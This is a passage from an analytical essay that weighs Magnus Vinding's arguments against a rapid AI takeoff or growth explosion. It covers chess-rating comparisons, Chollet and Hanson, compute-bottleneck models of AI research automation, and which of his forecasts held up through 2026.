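However, the capacity for culture is a product of individual brains. Chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories are surrounded by human culture but do not learn its science. Vinding himself lists the main mental differences as the ability to learn language, a strong tendency to learn from others, and cooperation. In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind describe animals and humans as having taken very different evolutionary paths to intelligence. Culture may account for most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, but a change in brains made culture possible.

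Vinding partly answers this objection. He says that early humans presumably had roughly our potential for language and science, but could not learn what no culture yet taught. A better brain was therefore not enough, and the results took thousands of years to arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that a better mind would transform the world at once on its own, but a weaker reason to expect AI to be slow, because an AI does not have to create a culture first. One commenter on the forum post observed that language models draw heavily on the culture stored on the internet, and that the same programs might have achieved little in 1950.

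The claim that the step cannot be repeated has a similar gap. Language can be invented for the first time only once, but there may be other steps of the same kind, and copying a trained mind is a plausible one. Another commenter noted that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while a trained AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. This seems to be more than a difference of degree, since no school can turn one excellent engineer into a million within hours. Vinding does not consider in his essay what would follow if a data center could. The bottlenecks he describes in hardware and energy may still apply.

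### What chess ratings show

The chimpanzee comparison often comes with a scale on which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. On such a scale a machine would pass from dull human to genius almost at once. Vinding had already used chess against this picture in 2018, and the 2020 essay develops the example with a wider range of players. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

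1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half.

| Weaker and stronger player | Gap in points | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) and best human ever (2882) | 2,582 | about 1 point in 3 million games |
| "Expert" (2100) and best human ever | 782 | 1.1 percent |
| Best human ever and perfect player (estimated 3600) | 718 | 1.6 percent |

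By this measure, the human range is more than three times as wide as the range above it. Vinding adds that computers needed about a million times more computing power to beat Kasparov in 1997 than to beat a novice.

The estimate for perfect play looks doubtful, though. By the mid-2020s, the strongest chess programs had ratings of about 3600 or higher, and new versions were still beating old ones. These ratings come from games between programs and are not directly comparable with human ratings. Either the ceiling is higher than Vinding's figure or the two scales do not match, so the 700 points are unreliable.

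Equal gaps in rating also need not be equal gaps in ability. Elo ratings measure only how often one player beats another. Chess between two nearly flawless players usually ends in a draw, even if one of them sees much further ahead, so ratings bunch together near the top. Go rarely ends in a draw, and it seems to leave more room above the best humans. In DeepMind's ratings, the final version of AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points above the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. With a gap that size, the weaker side would win about one game in 4,000. Ratings from games between programs may exaggerate the gap, but the example shows how much the room above the best humans depends on the game. Vinding concedes that chess does not reflect all relevant abilities. He uses it only to question the idea that humans occupy a narrow band of ability, and it works well for that purpose.

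Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, apply a similar argument to practical ability. They separate intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. This resembles Vinding's distinction between cognitive and goal-achieving ability. Human intelligence has changed little over history while techne has improved enormously, and techne also varies more from person to person. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually, and that human organizations could control them. This conclusion depends on how fast machines move through the human range. Computers took decades to do so in chess, while AlphaGo Zero took three days in Go, although decades of research and better hardware had made that possible.

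### Where Vinding, Chollet and Hanson disagree

Chollet has since shifted his argument from limits set by the environment to a limit on intelligence itself. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency in turning experience and prior knowledge into new skills. In a 2026 post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where any improvement eventually becomes marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. A limit on what a system can learn from each example does not limit how fast it learns or how many copies of it can run. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still get through years of study in a day.

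Hanson still expects a growth explosion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a rebuttal to his 2023 post *AI Risk, Again*, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. He judges AI mainly by how many jobs it takes over, and has said that by this measure human-level AI could be a century away. His emphasis on shared culture is similar to Vinding's account of human history.

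*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) connects views about intelligence to views about the dangers of AI. Realists see superintelligence as the main risk and look for a single way to align AI with human aims, while pluralists expect different threats in different domains. Vinding, Chollet and Hanson all lean toward the pluralists, but they disagree about growth.

| Question | Vinding | Chollet | Hanson |
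|---|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | Either one mind's cognitive ability or the much broader ability to achieve goals | Efficiency in learning new skills, always specialized and largely dependent on culture | Mostly a summary of many separate mental abilities |
| What limits progress? | Many bottlenecks, including hardware and energy | Harder discoveries and whichever part of the system has not improved | The slow accumulation and spread of small innovations, and the supply of human workers |
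| Is a local takeoff likely? | No | No | No |
| Is a growth explosion likely? | No | No, if progress stays roughly linear | Yes, probably within a few centuries |

In 2022 Vinding listed Chollet among the people whose views mostly resemble his own, and called Hanson harder to categorize, because Hanson shares his doubts about a local takeoff but not about a growth explosion. Vinding and Hanson disagree about what happens when machines can do nearly all human work. Hanson thinks the economy could then grow as fast as factories can produce new workers. Vinding thinks those factories would still be short of energy and hardware.

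## The argument from economic growth and how it has fared, 2021 to 2026

Vinding's book argues mainly from how people make things. In later essays he added an argument from growth statistics. Computers have been overtaking people at one mental task after another since about 1950, so if a lack of thinking power were the main thing holding growth back, growth should have been speeding up for decades, but it has slowed down. He collected the first figures in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), and in 2022 he published a longer essay comparing two simple models of the future.

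### Model 1 and Model 2

Model 1 is the view that human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. Model 2 is the view that it is one significant bottleneck among many, including manufacturing and energy. On Model 1, machines overtake people at the abilities that matter most for growth quite suddenly, perhaps within months or weeks, while on Model 2 this takes many decades or even centuries. Vinding presents the models as opposite ends of a spectrum and places himself nearer to Model 2.

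He uses 2040 as an example but says the exact year is not important. If Model 1 is right, machines will have surpassed virtually all human cognitive abilities by then, and the economy will be doubling every few months or weeks. If Model 2 is right, technology will keep improving roughly along existing trend lines, even if AI surpasses people in 80, 90 or 100 percent of cognitive abilities.

Economists and futurists use "explosive growth" for very different speeds:

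| The economy doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3 percent |
| 2.6 years | 30 percent |
| year | 100 percent |
| two months | 6,300 percent |
| week | about 450 quadrillion percent |

An economy that doubles every two months becomes 64 times as large in a year, which is growth of 6,300 percent. Vinding gives a probability of less than 20 percent that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year. He gives no date. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered a much lower threshold, growth of more than 30 percent a year, and thought it plausible this century. According to Vinding, "plausible" here means a probability above 10 percent, and Davidson thought a slowdown even more likely. The two forecasts are therefore compatible. A probability just under 20 percent is also worth taking seriously,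 given how much such an event would change.

Vinding also does not think that slower growth would make AI safe. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he writes of "a massive moral urgency" in avoiding horrific futures controlled by AI, and sees a similar urgency in avoiding those controlled by humans.

### Slowing growth and physical limits

The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Over the same period, software did a growing share of the work of designing new technology. Vinding tentatively concludes that superhuman software brings diminishing returns in growth rates. He calls each of his observations weak evidence and relies on their combination.

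Vinding also uses the long historical record to argue against Hanson, who expects another jump in growth because there have been jumps before. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and it grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the beginning. In the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, which Vinding uses, every earlier run of three doublings ended with faster growth than it began with, including the one from 600 BC to 1715. Vinding suspects that the growth rate peaked around 1960. He makes a similar point about a model by David Roodman, which extrapolates the long acceleration of the past. Actual growth from 1980 to 2019 was consistently near the bottom of the model's range.

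Economic growth has slowed, but much of the slowdown has little to do with computers. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 1.2 percent in the 2010s, which accounts for roughly a third of the fall in economic growth. The arithmetic for Vinding's book also suggests that a process speeds up greatly only once machines do nearly all the work. If so, his opponents should also expect decades of partial automation without acceleration. Vinding considers a version of this reply, in which growth explodes only after machines master some crucial skill, such as planning or programming. He answers that better planning would not remove the limits on making hardware, which depends heavily on the machines factories already have.

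Vinding's hardware evidence comes from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Their combined performance grew exponentially from the early 1990s until about 2013, then fell below that trend. By 2021, all 500 together were slower than the fastest one alone would have been if the trend had continued. He expected the slowdown to hold back AI, because progress in software had depended heavily on progress in hardware.

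Other machines are close to physical limits. Electric motors and pumps are about 90 percent efficient, and the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of light, so a perfect panel would be less than 2.5 times as efficient. Signals already cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light. Improvements of this kind helped drive growth in the twentieth century and can't be repeated.

Readers of the 2022 essay objected that Vinding had picked favorable examples. One pointed out that a heat pump working across a difference of 10°C could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. Crops capture only around 0.1 percent of the sunlight that falls on a field. Another reader added that growth usually comes from new technologies rather than from perfecting old ones. For example, a perfect electric motor does not prevent anyone from building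 a new kind of power plant. Vinding replied that he had not meant the examples to be representative and that growth still had plenty of room. Physical limits are a good reason to expect growth to end eventually, but they are weak evidence of how fast it could be before then.

### Whether copied AI workers would restart the acceleration

The most probing objection came from a commenter who accepted most of Model 2 and still expected explosive growth. The commenter argued that for most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra people. AI could restore the loop, because a company could build a skilled robot in days or copy a program, whereas more money cannot produce a skilled adult any sooner. More output would then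 again produce more workers, who would produce more ideas. This argument does not depend on one bottleneck dominating or on machines overtaking people suddenly.

Vinding called this kind of loop "by far the most plausible conjecture" about how growth could explode, but he still doubted it for two reasons. First, the number of innovations per person has been falling, so each additional worker, human or artificial, would contribute less than the last. Second, the workers would need chips, robots and energy, all produced at explosive rates. In his example, if the number of industrial robots keeps growing by about 12 percent a year, and robots one day make up the working population, falling innovation per robot would keep economic growth below 12 percent.

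The commenter considered the fall in innovation the best argument on Vinding's side, but not a decisive one. Total innovation can rise while innovation per head falls, as long as the number of heads grows fast enough. The current growth of robots is a poor guide to their future growth, because companies have little reason to buy general-purpose robots until they work better than the alternatives. The commenter compared this to using the number of fusion plants being built now to predict how many the world will build once fusion is cheap.

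This reply succeeds against the 12 percent figure. It does not show how fast hardware could grow, but AI chips now provide some evidence of that. The world's total computing power for AI has recently more than doubled each year, growing far faster than the number of robots Vinding cites. But an industry that is small compared with the world economy can grow this fast by drawing money, electricity and factory space from other industries, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

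### Whether software progress would be enough

AI could avoid the wait for factories if better software alone kept the loop going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. If AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software lets the same chips run more of these artificial researchers, who improve the software further. But new ideas also get harder to find. Whether the process speeds up depends on *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, while each doubling comes sooner than the last if it is above 1.

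Estimates based on past AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

The condition that nothing else gets in the way is the one Vinding would dispute. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power, and better software does not create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into an equation for the quality of algorithms, *A*:

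rate of improvement of *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *K* is the computing power available for research, *L* is the amount of thinking done by people or machines, and *F* combines them into research effort. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and θ sets the overall scale. When AI replaces researchers, *L* rises along with *A*, but *K* stays fixed until someone builds more chips.

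The outcome then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for a shortage of chips, and progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, even with unlimited artificial researchers. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

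They tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of about 2.6, so an explosion is possible. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and experiments of that size became more expensive. Counting experiments instead of raw computing power gives a σ of about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

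The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Vinding's hardware bottleneck could therefore stop a software explosion or matter little.

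Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed and list further obstacles, such as training runs that can last three months or more and tasks that resist automation. Even if AI became generally superhuman, they write, it might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion in software could thus happen without a growth explosion, at least for a while, which would refute Vinding's doubts about the first but not the second.

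### The forecasts that failed

Vinding wrote in 2021 that the exponential growth of the largest AI training runs "does not appear to have continued after 2018". This was a fair reading of the data at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, used no more than about twice the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero from 2017. But the growth had only paused. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3 had three years earlier, and the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long term.

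Vinding had also taken DeepMind's losses, which rose from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018, as a sign that the spending was unsustainable. Investors went on to pay far more. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are now spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Most of the new chips are in commercial data centers that are not on the supercomputer list, so the list became a poor measure of the hardware available for AI.

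In March 2023 he added an appendix to the 2022 essay, arguing that the relative growth in AI capabilities would probably slow within a few years. He gave three independent reasons:

- **Cost.** If the largest models kept growing at their average rate since 2012, training one would cost more than the entire US GDP by about 2026.
- **Memory.** The computing needs of language models were growing about 750-fold every two years, while the capacity and speed of memory at most doubled.
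- **Data.** Developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026.

Vinding was partly right about cost. Training runs had grown more than tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, and nobody kept that up. He noted that the extrapolation relied on an average rate and that growth had recently been slower. But the models' capabilities did not grow more slowly as a result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of capability with their trends since 2023 and finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three. One of the three is the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a sudden jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that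 take human experts hours or days, up from only seconds in 2023.

The shortage of text mattered less than Vinding expected because models can also learn from their own successful attempts at mathematics and programming. Vinding had written that AI might generate large amounts of good data itself, but he did not think this likely enough to change the forecast. The limit has not entirely disappeared. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, and learning from attempts is harder in fields such as biology, where each test is slow and expensive. Vinding last updated the appendix in September 2024, the month in which OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

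AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI also wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Some of the work is still too hard for AI. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

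Part of the research therefore still depends on people. But Vinding expected software gains to arrive gradually, along existing trends, and by Epoch AI's measures the trend in capabilities has become steeper. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how, after a period of skepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

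### The forecasts that have held

Economic growth has hardly changed. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew a little over 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, close to its average in the 2010s. If AI has raised output, the effect is still too small to see in these figures. Chan and colleagues point out that success on benchmarks does not always make real work more productive.

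Vinding's most precise forecast, in the appendix, gave a less than 10 percent chance that US or world GDP would more than double by 2027. This is almost certain to come true, because an economy growing at 3 percent a year grows by only about 13 percent in four years. He deserves only modest credit, because most economists would have said the same, and so would many people who expect an explosion later.

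Machines improved faster than Vinding expected and output barely responded, which is the pattern Model 2 implies. If AI progress had slowed as he predicted, steady economic growth would have been weak evidence about Model 2, since there would have been no great advance in machine cognition to test it. This combination of fast AI progress and steady growth counts against the simplest version of Model 1, in which growth climbs steadily as machines surpass people at more and more tasks. It counts much less against the version in which growth takes off only after machines can do nearly everything. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they are probably getting close. Companies also need time to reorganize around a new technology, so some of the missing growth may be delayed.
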